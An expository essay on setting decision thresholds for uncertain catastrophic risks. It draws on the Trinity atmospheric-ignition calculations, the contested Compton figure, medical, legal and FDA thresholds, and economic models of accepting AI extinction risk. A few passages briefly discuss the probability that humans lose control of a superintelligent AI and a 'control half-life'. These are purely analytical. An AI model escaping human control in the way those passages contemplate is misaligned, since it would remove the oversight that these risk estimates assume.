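# Decision thresholds for acting on uncertain safety estimates when the worst outcome is catastrophic

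## What it means to act on an uncertain safety estimate

People and institutions often have to decide whether to launch, license, release or stop something before anyone knows how safe it is. They usually have a risk estimate, which is a judgement, in numbers or words, of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. To act on it, they also need a decision threshold, which is the level of estimated risk at which the choice changes, for example from release to delay. In ordinary matters they can adjust the threshold by trial and error, but a catastrophe may leave nobody to adjust it. Physicists faced an extreme form of this problem in the 1940s, when they asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

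### The question of atmospheric ignition

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to study bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that a nuclear explosion would heat the surrounding air far beyond any temperature known on Earth. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction would spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, and Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, checked whether it could happen. In a 1991 interview printed in John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

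Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fuller argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, so it may differ in some details from the reasoning available before the test. The report compares the rate at which hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy through radiation from fast electrons. A fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes instead of heating the next layer.

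Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that practically every sufficiently energetic collision caused a reaction. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, which they found disquieting, but they thought that only bombs far larger than any then being considered could reach the worrying range. Even then, a further loss of energy to light would quench the reaction. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable. They reported a ratio of losses to gains and did not give a probability.

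### The figure attributed to Compton

Compton's famous risk threshold comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to the passage in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told Buck he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the earth had proved to be more than "approximately three in one million". Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower and that the project continued.

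Bethe rejected the story. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied there: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Philip Ball gives a different reason for doubt in *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus): many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is hard to know how much of the interview took place. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) quotes Compton's recollection of the episode, which includes no number.

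In support of Buck's account, AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that Compton lived for three more years, lectured until the end, and never disputed it. The paper concludes that he probably did set the limit. That conclusion relies heavily on his silence, and LA-602 contains no calculation that would yield her figure. It seems safer to treat the limit as Buck's report of what Compton said.

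The number has also changed between accounts. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times Buck's figure, and calls the story apocryphal. Their group, which includes the physicist Max Tegmark, named the "Compton constant" after it, defined as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI system. In Buck's article, the figure was a limit on how much risk Compton would accept. The Compton constant is an estimate of how much risk there is, so knowing it precisely would not be enough to decide whether to proceed.

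### Hazard, estimate, confidence and threshold

To follow the dispute between Buck's version and Bethe's, it helps to distinguish the hazard, the estimate of its probability, the confidence that estimate deserves, and the threshold at which someone acts.

The hazard is the thing that could do harm, here a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air. It should be described narrowly, because an estimate covers only the hazard that somebody thought to describe. An estimate of zero for ignition, for example, would not rule out other harm from the bomb. The physicist Wiescher, interviewed for Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, said that Oppenheimer's colleagues were right about ignition but overlooked the bomb's burst of neutrons, which react with nitrogen to leave long-lived radioactive material.

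Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Ignition would kill everyone, but the size of the loss depends on who is counted. AI Impacts multiplies Buck's figure by the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 and gets about 7,000 expected deaths. If future generations are also counted, the lowest population estimate it cites raises the result to 30 million.

The probability estimate for ignition was low from the start and stayed low, but Bethe's wording varied. He called ignition "simply impossible" in his reply to Dudley, while Time reported that he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee it was only "extremely unlikely".

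The hazard was as unreal in 1942 as in 1975, but by 1975 physicists had much better grounds for saying so. Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" and in need of detailed examination. Thirty years later, Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, could draw on measured reaction rates and computer models in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975). His staff simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air with reaction rates deliberately set far too high, and the burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. A model sea with more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that fuses most easily, also failed to burn.

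It is harder to settle how much confidence the estimate deserved on the morning of the Trinity test. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain, and worried only that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Ord is less comfortable, because wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, the scientists badly wanted the bomb to be usable, and American weapons scientists later got the yield of a hydrogen bomb wrong by a factor of three. Ord suggests that one team could have worked through the problem independently and another could have argued against proceeding, though quite possibly neither step would have changed the estimate.

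The person deciding sets the threshold. Compton's recollection, as Ord quotes it, includes the remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that is a threshold of zero, so any chance at all would have stopped the project. Buck's figure is a different threshold, tiny but above zero, and is compatible with the same physics and calculations.

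Any threshold for acting trades false alarms against missed hazards. A false alarm is a burdensome precaution against a hazard that was not real. If Compton had cancelled the bomb over the risk of atmospheric ignition, that would have been a false alarm, and he feared that cancelling might lead to a German victory. A missed hazard is a real hazard that no one took precautions against. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed hazards. One way to set the threshold is to find the break-even probability, at which acting and not acting have the same expected loss.

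### Per use, per year and in total

A limit on probability means nothing until it has a unit. Suppose, against the evidence, that every nuclear explosion carried an independent three-in-a-million chance of igniting the air. If *p* is the probability per use and *n* the number of uses, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each explosion carries a risk of three in a million, 100 explosions a year carry a total risk of about 3 in 10,000, and thirty years at that rate carry about 0.9 per cent. If three in a million is instead the limit for a whole year, each explosion can carry a risk of only 3 in 100 million. If it is the limit for the whole thirty-year programme, each can carry only one in a billion. The risk allowed per explosion therefore differs by a factor of up to 3,000, depending on what the limit applies to. Buck's wording doesn't settle which she meant,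 since she wrote both of "the atomic explosion" and of proceeding with "the project".

Engels and colleagues apply the formula to AI. If attempts to keep a powerful system under control recur at regular intervals, and a single failure is permanent, the probability of still being in control falls exponentially. They therefore propose a "control half-life", the time it takes for that probability to fall to one half. In the bomb example, the half-life would be about 231,000 explosions, or about 2,300 years at 100 explosions a year. Halving the number of explosions per year would double the half-life in years but would not make any single explosion safer.

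Published risk limits need to be converted to the same time period before they can be compared. In 1999, physicists at CERN put an upper bound of two in a hundred million on the chance that a new American particle collider would create a dangerous form of matter and destroy the planet, and called the bound safe and stringent. According to AI Impacts, the physicist Adrian Kent replied that this would still mean 120 expected deaths over ten years of operation, and that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, without counting future generations. Spread over the ten years, the CERN bound is two in a billion per year, about two million times Kent's limit.

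Multiplying the risk across repeated uses assumes that each use is an independent chance of disaster, which is wrong for atmospheric ignition. Engineers call uncertainty from chance variation aleatory. For example, a few bombs of one proven design will fizzle because parts differ, and no amount of study can show in advance exactly which. Uncertainty about atmospheric ignition is instead epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. Nitrogen either sustains a fusion fire under given conditions or it does not, and the answer is the same every time.

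The distinction changes the total risk from repeated explosions. If three in a million expressed a physicist's doubt about nitrogen, almost all the risk would come from the first explosion. After a safe first explosion, a thousand identical ones would add almost no risk, so the total would stay at about three in a million. A much larger bomb would partly renew the doubt, because it would expose the air to conditions that no earlier explosion had tested. Research can also reduce this kind of doubt before anyone takes the risk, although the Livermore calculations did so only afterward.

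Bethe and Dudley disagreed partly because they meant different things by "probability". Bethe was right that ignition is not a matter of probabilities if a probability is the share of explosions that would end the world, because that share is zero. But a probability can also express how sure someone is entitled to be before the facts are known, and in that sense the probability of ignition was above zero in 1942, between Teller's question and Bethe's answer.

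### Why evidence cannot set the threshold

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the general argument in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. It is sensible to demand more certainty about the drug, even if the statistics are the same. Deciding whether to accept a hypothesis therefore requires judging how bad it would be to be wrong, as well as measuring how probable the hypothesis is.

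Rudner also wrote about the atomic bomb, six years before Buck's article. He said it would be instructive to learn how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and why they had not required a higher one. He wondered whether they had ever consciously framed the question that way.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences, rather than accept hypotheses themselves. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions with very different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. An astronomer who wants to know whether nitrogen burns in stars can tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable at a bomb test. Rudner had anticipated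 this reply and objected that reporting a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that a person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a further claim about it.

The two men agree that whoever finally acts needs a threshold and that the evidence does not supply one. They disagree about whether the scientist can leave that judgement to others, and practice only partly supports Jeffrey's view that the scientist can. The physicists whom the collider's own laboratory asked to assess it came close to his ideal. They first described their bounds on the risk as comfortable, but in the final version they dropped the word and wrote that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. But their bounds ranged from one in 100,000 down to two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions, and somebody had to choose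 which to rely on. LA-602 had made a similar choice by deliberately exaggerating the danger wherever knowledge was lacking. This was sensible, and it rested on a judgement that a missed hazard would be far worse than a false alarm. A decision maker who took the result for a neutral estimate and then applied a very cautious threshold would have counted the same caution twice.

Jeffrey's division of labour also requires someone other than the estimator to make the decision. Within the wartime bomb project, a handful of people raised the question, did the calculations and judged the answer good enough, and the public heard nothing about it for years. Kent wanted the acceptable limit agreed well before any risky experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help assess whether it could meet that limit.

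## How the size of the losses sets the threshold

If everyone agrees on how probable a harm is, the decision threshold depends on how much loss a precaution would cause and how much it would prevent. Writers on medicine, law and drug approval have derived thresholds this way, ranging from below 10 per cent to above 90 per cent.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability of the harm and *L* the loss if it happens. Without a precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. A precaution costs *C* whether or not the hazard is real, and removes a share *e* of the expected loss, so that *e* = 1 means complete protection. With the precaution, the expected loss is the cost plus whatever harm still gets through. The precaution pays when

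$$C + (1-e)pL < pL$$

Subtracting (1 − *e*)*pL* from both sides leaves *C* < *epL*, and dividing by *eL* gives

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

For a precaution that works perfectly, the break-even probability is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If the precaution costs 10, the threshold is 1 per cent for a possible loss of 1,000 and 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000, for a possible loss of 1,000,000. A harm with a probability of 0.1 per cent is a tenth of the first threshold and a hundred times the second, so it justifies the precaution only in the second case. Calling a harm "very unlikely" therefore doesn't settle whether to guard against it, because the answer also depends on the size of the loss.

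A less effective precaution is worth taking only at a higher probability. If it removes only half the loss, both thresholds double. If it removes 1 per cent of a loss of 1,000, it can never save more than it costs, because the most it could save is 10, which equals its cost. Against a loss of 1,000,000, the same precaution is worth taking once the probability passes 0.1 per cent. Very large losses can therefore justify measures that barely work, but only if they have some effect, so the estimate of *e* deserves as much scrutiny as the estimate of *p*.

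### False alarms and missed hazards

The same threshold follows from comparing the two possible mistakes. The table gives the loss in each case. The bottom row gives the regret, which is the loss from the worse choice minus the loss from the better one in that column.

| | Hazard is real | Hazard is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | *C* + (1 − *e*)*L* | *C* |
| Do without it | *L* | 0 |
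| Regret from the wrong choice | *M* = *eL* − *C* | *F* = *C* |

*F* is the regret from a false alarm and *M* the regret from a missed hazard. *M* is smaller than *L*, because someone who had taken the precaution would still have paid for it and suffered any harm it failed to stop. Going without the precaution is a mistake with probability *p*, and taking it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. The precaution pays when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, so the threshold is

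$$p^* = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Substituting the values from the table gives *C*/(*eL*) again. The version with *F* and *M* is more general because the regrets can include anything that makes one outcome worse than another, such as damage from the precaution itself. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two regrets. It is 50 per cent when they are equal and 1 per cent when a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

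When the choice is whether to release a product, the precaution is to hold it back, and *F* is the benefit people lose if the product would have been safe. A valuable product therefore has a higher threshold than a trivial one that could do the same harm.

Anyone who uses a low threshold correctly should expect most of the hazards they act on to turn out not to be real. Of a hundred unrelated hazards that each have a probability just above 1 per cent, about 99 will be false alarms. A long record of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the threshold was too low. A critic would need to show that the precautions caused larger losses than people thought, or that the hazards turned out to be real less often than the estimates implied.

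### When to treat a patient

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this reasoning to medicine in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease can treat or not treat, and the patient either has the disease or doesn't. As *The threshold model revisited* explains their model, each of the four outcomes has a utility, a number for how good the patient's resulting health is. The benefit *B* is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. The harm *H* is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

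$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

This is the same formula, with *H* in place of *F* and *B* in place of *M*. If treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it hurts the healthy, the threshold is 10 per cent. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of low and high thresholds. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

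The 1975 formula accounts only for uncertainty about the diagnosis. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) adds the chance that the treatment fails, the medical counterpart of *e*. It also rearranges the formula to find how reliable a treatment must be before it is worth giving at a particular probability of illness.

### How sure a jury should be

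In law the same formula produces a high threshold. The legal scholar John Kaplan applied it to trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), and Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), works through the steps. Let *P* be the probability of guilt, *D*ᵢ the harm of convicting an innocent person and *D*g the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting has an expected harm of (1 − *P*)*D*ᵢ and acquitting has an expected harm of *PD*g, so the jury should convict when

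$$P > \frac{1}{1+D_g/D_i}$$

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold probability of guilt for conviction is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which resembles the "balance of probabilities" standard in ordinary civil cases. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that courts avoid defining the standard of proof yet readily endorse Blackstone's number.

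The threshold for conviction is high because a false alarm, which here means a wrongful conviction, is the worse mistake. If a missed hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the same arithmetic gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, calls it absurd to apply legal formulas such as Blackstone's to surgery, where the threshold should depend on what treatment would do for the patient. Similarly, it would make little sense to require proof beyond reasonable doubt that a dam is about to fail before evacuating the valley.

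Blackstone's sentence can also lead readers to confuse how bad the mistakes are with how often they happen. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that a 91 per cent threshold need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries distinguish them from the innocent. Suppose 1,000 defendants each face evidence that makes guilt 95 per cent probable. Juries with a 91 per cent threshold will convict them all, producing about 50 wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals.

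Ligertwood's main objection is that criminal courts don't adjust the standard of proof to the consequences. He imagines a man on trial for burglary in a district that has had many burglaries. The man has a bad record, no job and no dependants. A jury might think that freeing him if he is guilty would do enormous harm, and that convicting him if he is innocent would do little. The formula would then let the jury convict on slight evidence, which the law has never allowed.

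Civil courts have sometimes come closer to Kaplan's approach. In *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw*, a 1938 Australian divorce case over alleged adultery, Justice Dixon held that the seriousness of a finding's consequences affects whether the evidence is sufficient. But Ligertwood notes that a judge in a road accident case is supposed to ignore whether the driver has insurance, even though insurance largely determines who bears the loss. Some judges may also adjust the criminal standard in practice. Lundberg (2017), in *The Economics of Judge and Jury Decision Making*, found that American federal trial data were consistent with judges requiring more proof for more serious crimes.

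Günther (2026) defends Kaplan's approach in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* and avoids the burglary problem by counting only failures to give people what they deserve, with extra weight for undeserved punishment. The benefit of locking up a likely reoffender no longer counts, and the threshold can never fall below 50 per cent. On an illustrative scale where thirty years in prison makes a wrongful murder conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is again about 91 per cent. Günther uses the same arithmetic as Ligertwood's imagined jury but reaches the opposite verdict on the burglar, because they disagree about what belongs in *F* and *M*.

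Another answer is to let lawmakers set the threshold for a whole class of cases, so that nobody sets it with a particular defendant in mind. The US Supreme Court took this position in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which the 1996 article quotes, when it said that the standard "necessarily must be calibrated in advance".

### An error rate for each disease

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost always uses the same statistical limit to judge whether a drug works. According to its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), an ineffective drug should have no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a conventional trial. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the limit that would minimise the expected harm to patients for each disease.

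Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper of the same title sets out the method. It compares a drug that works with one that does nothing except cause side effects, and gives each a 50 per cent chance before the trial. Approving the useless drug costs each patient 0.07 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. That figure comes from American data on the side effects of medical treatment. Rejecting the good drug costs each patient the severity of the disease, which the two economists calculate as

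$$c_2 = \frac{D+\mathrm{YLD}}{D+N}$$

Here *D* is the number of deaths from the disease in a year, *N* is the number of people living with it, and YLD is the years they live with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition is. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The method also counts harm during the trial, since some participants may take a useless drug, and a longer trial delays a good drug for everyone else. It then finds the combination of trial size and passing mark with the lowest expected harm.

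The threshold for approving a drug follows the break-even rule. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the best trial approves a drug once its chance of working exceeds 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9 per cent. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 58 per cent. In the 2019 article, an ineffective drug has a 23.9 to 27.8 per cent chance of approval for pancreatic cancer and a 1.2 to 1.5 per cent chance for prostate cancer. In the working paper, which covers 25 leading causes of death, that chance is 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3 per cent for diabetes. A single limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is therefore too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

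The percentages depend heavily on the method's assumptions. If a pancreatic cancer drug starts with a 60 per cent chance of working instead of 50, the best error rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. The method also counts the full severity of the disease as the loss from rejecting a good drug, as if every good drug were a complete cure. If a drug removed only a fifth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the break-even chance of working would rise from 9 to about 33 per cent. It seems reasonable to accept that deadly diseases without treatments warrant a looser limit on errors, but to treat the numbers as illustrations.

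The FDA's draft allows for this kind of reasoning in trials that use Bayesian statistics, which combine new data with earlier evidence. It says a sponsor might choose the passing mark that minimises expected loss, taking into account the seriousness of the disease and the consequences of both mistakes. The draft is not binding, and 2.5 per cent remains the usual limit.

### Several people and several options

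Real decisions often involve people who value the same losses differently. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company whose shareholders would pay for the lawsuits. Suppose the patients think that missing a good drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one, and the company thinks the reverse. The patients would then approve a drug if its chance of working was above 9 per cent, and the company only if it was above 91 per cent. If both put the chance at 50 per cent, the patients would approve the drug and the company would not, even though they agree on the facts.

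Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patients, doctors, executives and officials could estimate the two losses, with the FDA making the final decision. A board would make the disagreement explicit, but somebody would still have to decide how much each group's losses count. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on Kaplan list such comparisons between people among the method's assumptions.

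The threshold also changes when the decision-maker doesn't bear all the losses. The precaution in the earlier example costs 10 and fully prevents a loss of 1,000,000. If a company pays the whole cost but would suffer only a hundredth of the loss, it breaks even at a probability of 0.1 per cent, a hundred times the threshold for society as a whole. The company can reason correctly and still run a risk that the people exposed to it would reject. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but pays nothing for needless precautions will act at too low a probability.

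With more than two options, there is more than one threshold. Suppose a partial precaution costs 2 and removes 60 per cent of a possible loss of 1,000, while a full precaution costs 10 and removes all of it. The partial precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.33 per cent. Moving from partial to full protection costs 8 more and removes the other 40 per cent of the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 2 per cent. Without the partial option, the full precaution would be worth taking above 1 per cent. People who debate only whether to ban something or allow it can therefore set the threshold for a ban too low, because they leave out cheaper restrictions.

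Courts often lack such intermediate options, since a jury can't find a defendant partly guilty in proportion to the evidence. Drug regulators have more. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention staggered approval and the European regulator's work on adaptive licensing, and say their method could handle these by assigning a loss to each additional outcome. Testing first is another option, and Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives one threshold for starting to test and a higher one for treating without a test.

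### Lives and money on one scale

Every calculation above needs both losses in the same unit. Many people object that this is impossible when one loss is money and the other is human lives. They argue that no sum paid to others makes up for a death. Measuring both losses in health avoids using money, but it still requires weighing deaths against lesser harms. In the data behind the drug calculations, a year with mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005 and a death has a weight of 1, so 200 such years count as much as one death. Someone who refuses to trade lives for money may well refuse that trade too.

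The usual reply is that every threshold implies an exchange rate, whether or not anyone states it. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{M}{F} = \frac{1-p^*}{p^*}$$

Suppose an agency could spend $10 million to prevent an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and will do so only if the accident's probability is at least one in 1,000. At that probability it expects to save one life, so it is acting as if a life were worth $10 million. If it waits until the probability reaches one in 100, it is acting as if a life were worth $1 million. Its threshold implies a value for a life even if the agency never states one. The three-in-a-million limit that Buck attributed to Compton implies that ending mankind would be about 333,000 times as bad as needlessly giving up the bomb. A threshold of zero implies an infinite ratio, and whether any loss warrants one is a separate dispute.

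Montazerhodjat and Lo use the same step to work out what the FDA's limit implies. By their formulas, a 2.5 per cent error rate in a trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a good drug is best only if approving a useless drug is about three times as bad as rejecting a good one. That would fit a disease of severity 0.02, milder than any of the 25 they studied. But this inference holds only if somebody chose the limit to balance those harms, and they say the conventional error rates came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing. The implied ratio describes how the limit trades off the two harms to patients, but it may never have been anyone's judgement of how to weigh them.

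People who reject pricing lives can still use an implied rate to compare precautions. Suppose the agency spends $10 million per expected life saved in one programme and refuses to spend $1 million per life in another. Moving $10 million from the first to the second would save about ten lives instead of one. Total spending stays the same and only the number of lives saved changes, so the argument holds whatever one thinks a life is worth in money.

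## Why a catastrophic loss changes more than the arithmetic

Under the break-even formula, a loss a thousand times larger already lowers the threshold a thousandfold. Many people think this proportional rule is too lenient on catastrophes, and some regulators set limits that tighten faster than the number of deaths rises. The arguments for extra caution come from economics, probability theory and moral philosophy. Most of them concern the formula's inputs rather than the formula itself.

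### Diminishing utility

An extra $10,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives a number for how good a level of consumption is for the person who has it. The function flattens as consumption *c* rises, and in the standard family a single parameter, γ, sets how quickly:

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ if } \gamma\neq 1,\qquad u(c)=\ln c\ \text{ if } \gamma=1$$

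When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

This curvature makes the harm from a loss grow faster than the amount of money lost. Losing 90 per cent of one's consumption is nine times as large a loss in money as losing 10 per cent, but the loss in utility is about 22 times as large if γ is 1 and 81 times as large if γ is 2. Someone who compares losses in money will therefore set the threshold for guarding against the larger one too high.

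Curvature also shrinks the benefits of taking a risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper, 2023; *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the growth that AI might bring. He sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant to the utility of being alive, so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. That ratio comes from the usual American valuation of a life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 a year, and annual consumption of about $40,000.

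If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*. People today have a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. If their living standard would otherwise stay fixed for ever, jumping at once to unlimited wealth would raise their utility by a sixth, so they should refuse if the chance of dying in the attempt was above one in seven. With ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year, they would get half of that gain anyway, so the limit falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1 per cent.

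The table gives the highest one-time extinction risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile in Jones's calculation. Jones assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. Jones discounts future welfare by 1 per cent a year, before allowing for deaths.

| γ | Growth of 10 per cent a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10 per cent and half the death rate |
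|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Moving from the first row to the second cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of seven in the growth column and thirteen in the next. Once γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth does little to raise the acceptable risk. Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years to enjoy what they have. The last column is so different because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years don't lose their value in this model as extra consumption does. A person who might otherwise die of cancer can rationally accept a considerable risk of dying from AI if successful AI would cure the cancer.

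The figures also show that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on who decides. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poor people may also accept more risk than rich people, since they have more to gain from growth.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower limits with a similar method. They consider AI that raises growth to 30 per cent a year, and discount future welfare at 3 per cent. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is then 45 per cent if γ is 1, about 0.28 per cent if γ is 1.5, and about one in 87,000 if γ is 2. Most of the difference comes from their assumption about how good life already is. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better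 than death. If γ is 2, people already have 99.998 per cent of the greatest possible utility, so AI can add almost nothing. The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. Nobody spends money on safety as if that were true, so Jones's limits seem the better guide to how people trade wealth against survival.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also calculates how much a society should pay to reduce the risk if it goes ahead with A.I. He uses the same value of $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output.

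Jones's main case is a 1 per cent extinction risk that arrives in ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best budget is then 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which brings the risk down to 0.67 per cent. Jones assumed these figures for effectiveness, and the best budget depends heavily on them. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk, the best budget would be zero. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of output but was zero in a third of the runs. All these figures leave out the value of future generations.

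### When ruin ends the series

A gambler who loses one bet can make it up on later ones, but extinction leaves no later bets. If fifty releases each carry an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39 per cent. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent would mean limiting the risk from each release to about 0.02 per cent.

This does not show that every release needs a threshold fifty times stricter. A catastrophe at the first release would also destroy the benefits of the other 49, so the loss should include those benefits. Once it does, each release that passes the break-even test is worth its risk. It would be a mistake to weigh the benefit of each release against only the harm to people alive at the time.

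Even when losses are counted in full, maximising expected wealth can lead to almost certain ruin. Suppose each round of some venture has a 99 per cent chance of making the world 2 per cent richer and a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything. Each round raises expected wealth by almost 1 per cent, so anyone who maximises expected wealth will always play again. After 500 rounds, expected wealth is about 130 times what it was at the start, but the chance that anything survives is 0.7 per cent. The average is high only because the world would be 20,000 times richer in the rare case where it survives.

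As people get richer, further consumption is worth less to them and their lives are worth more, which gives them a reason to stop using an AI that raises growth but risks extinction. In a simpler version of his model, Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. The best time to stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. If γ is 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent.

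If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the best plan is never to start, whichever of those values γ has. Doubling the risk estimate would therefore take someone with a γ of 1 from 40 years of use to none. Jones calls his two values for the annual risk "completely made up", and nobody can measure the real one to within a factor of two. A cap on total risk does not remove that difficulty, but it does force people to say how many more times they expect to take the risk, which is easy to leave out when they judge one release at a time.

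### Fat tails

Real hazards range from minor accidents to the end of civilisation, so the expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows. Suppose that, from 1,000 deaths up to the whole world population, each tenfold increase in the death toll makes accidents at least that deadly ten times rarer. Accidents that kill over a million people then account for more than half of all expected deaths. If each tenfold increase makes them a hundred times rarer instead, accidents that kill over a million account for about a thousandth. Leaving these accidents out of the analysis would greatly understate the expected loss in the first case but barely change it in the second.

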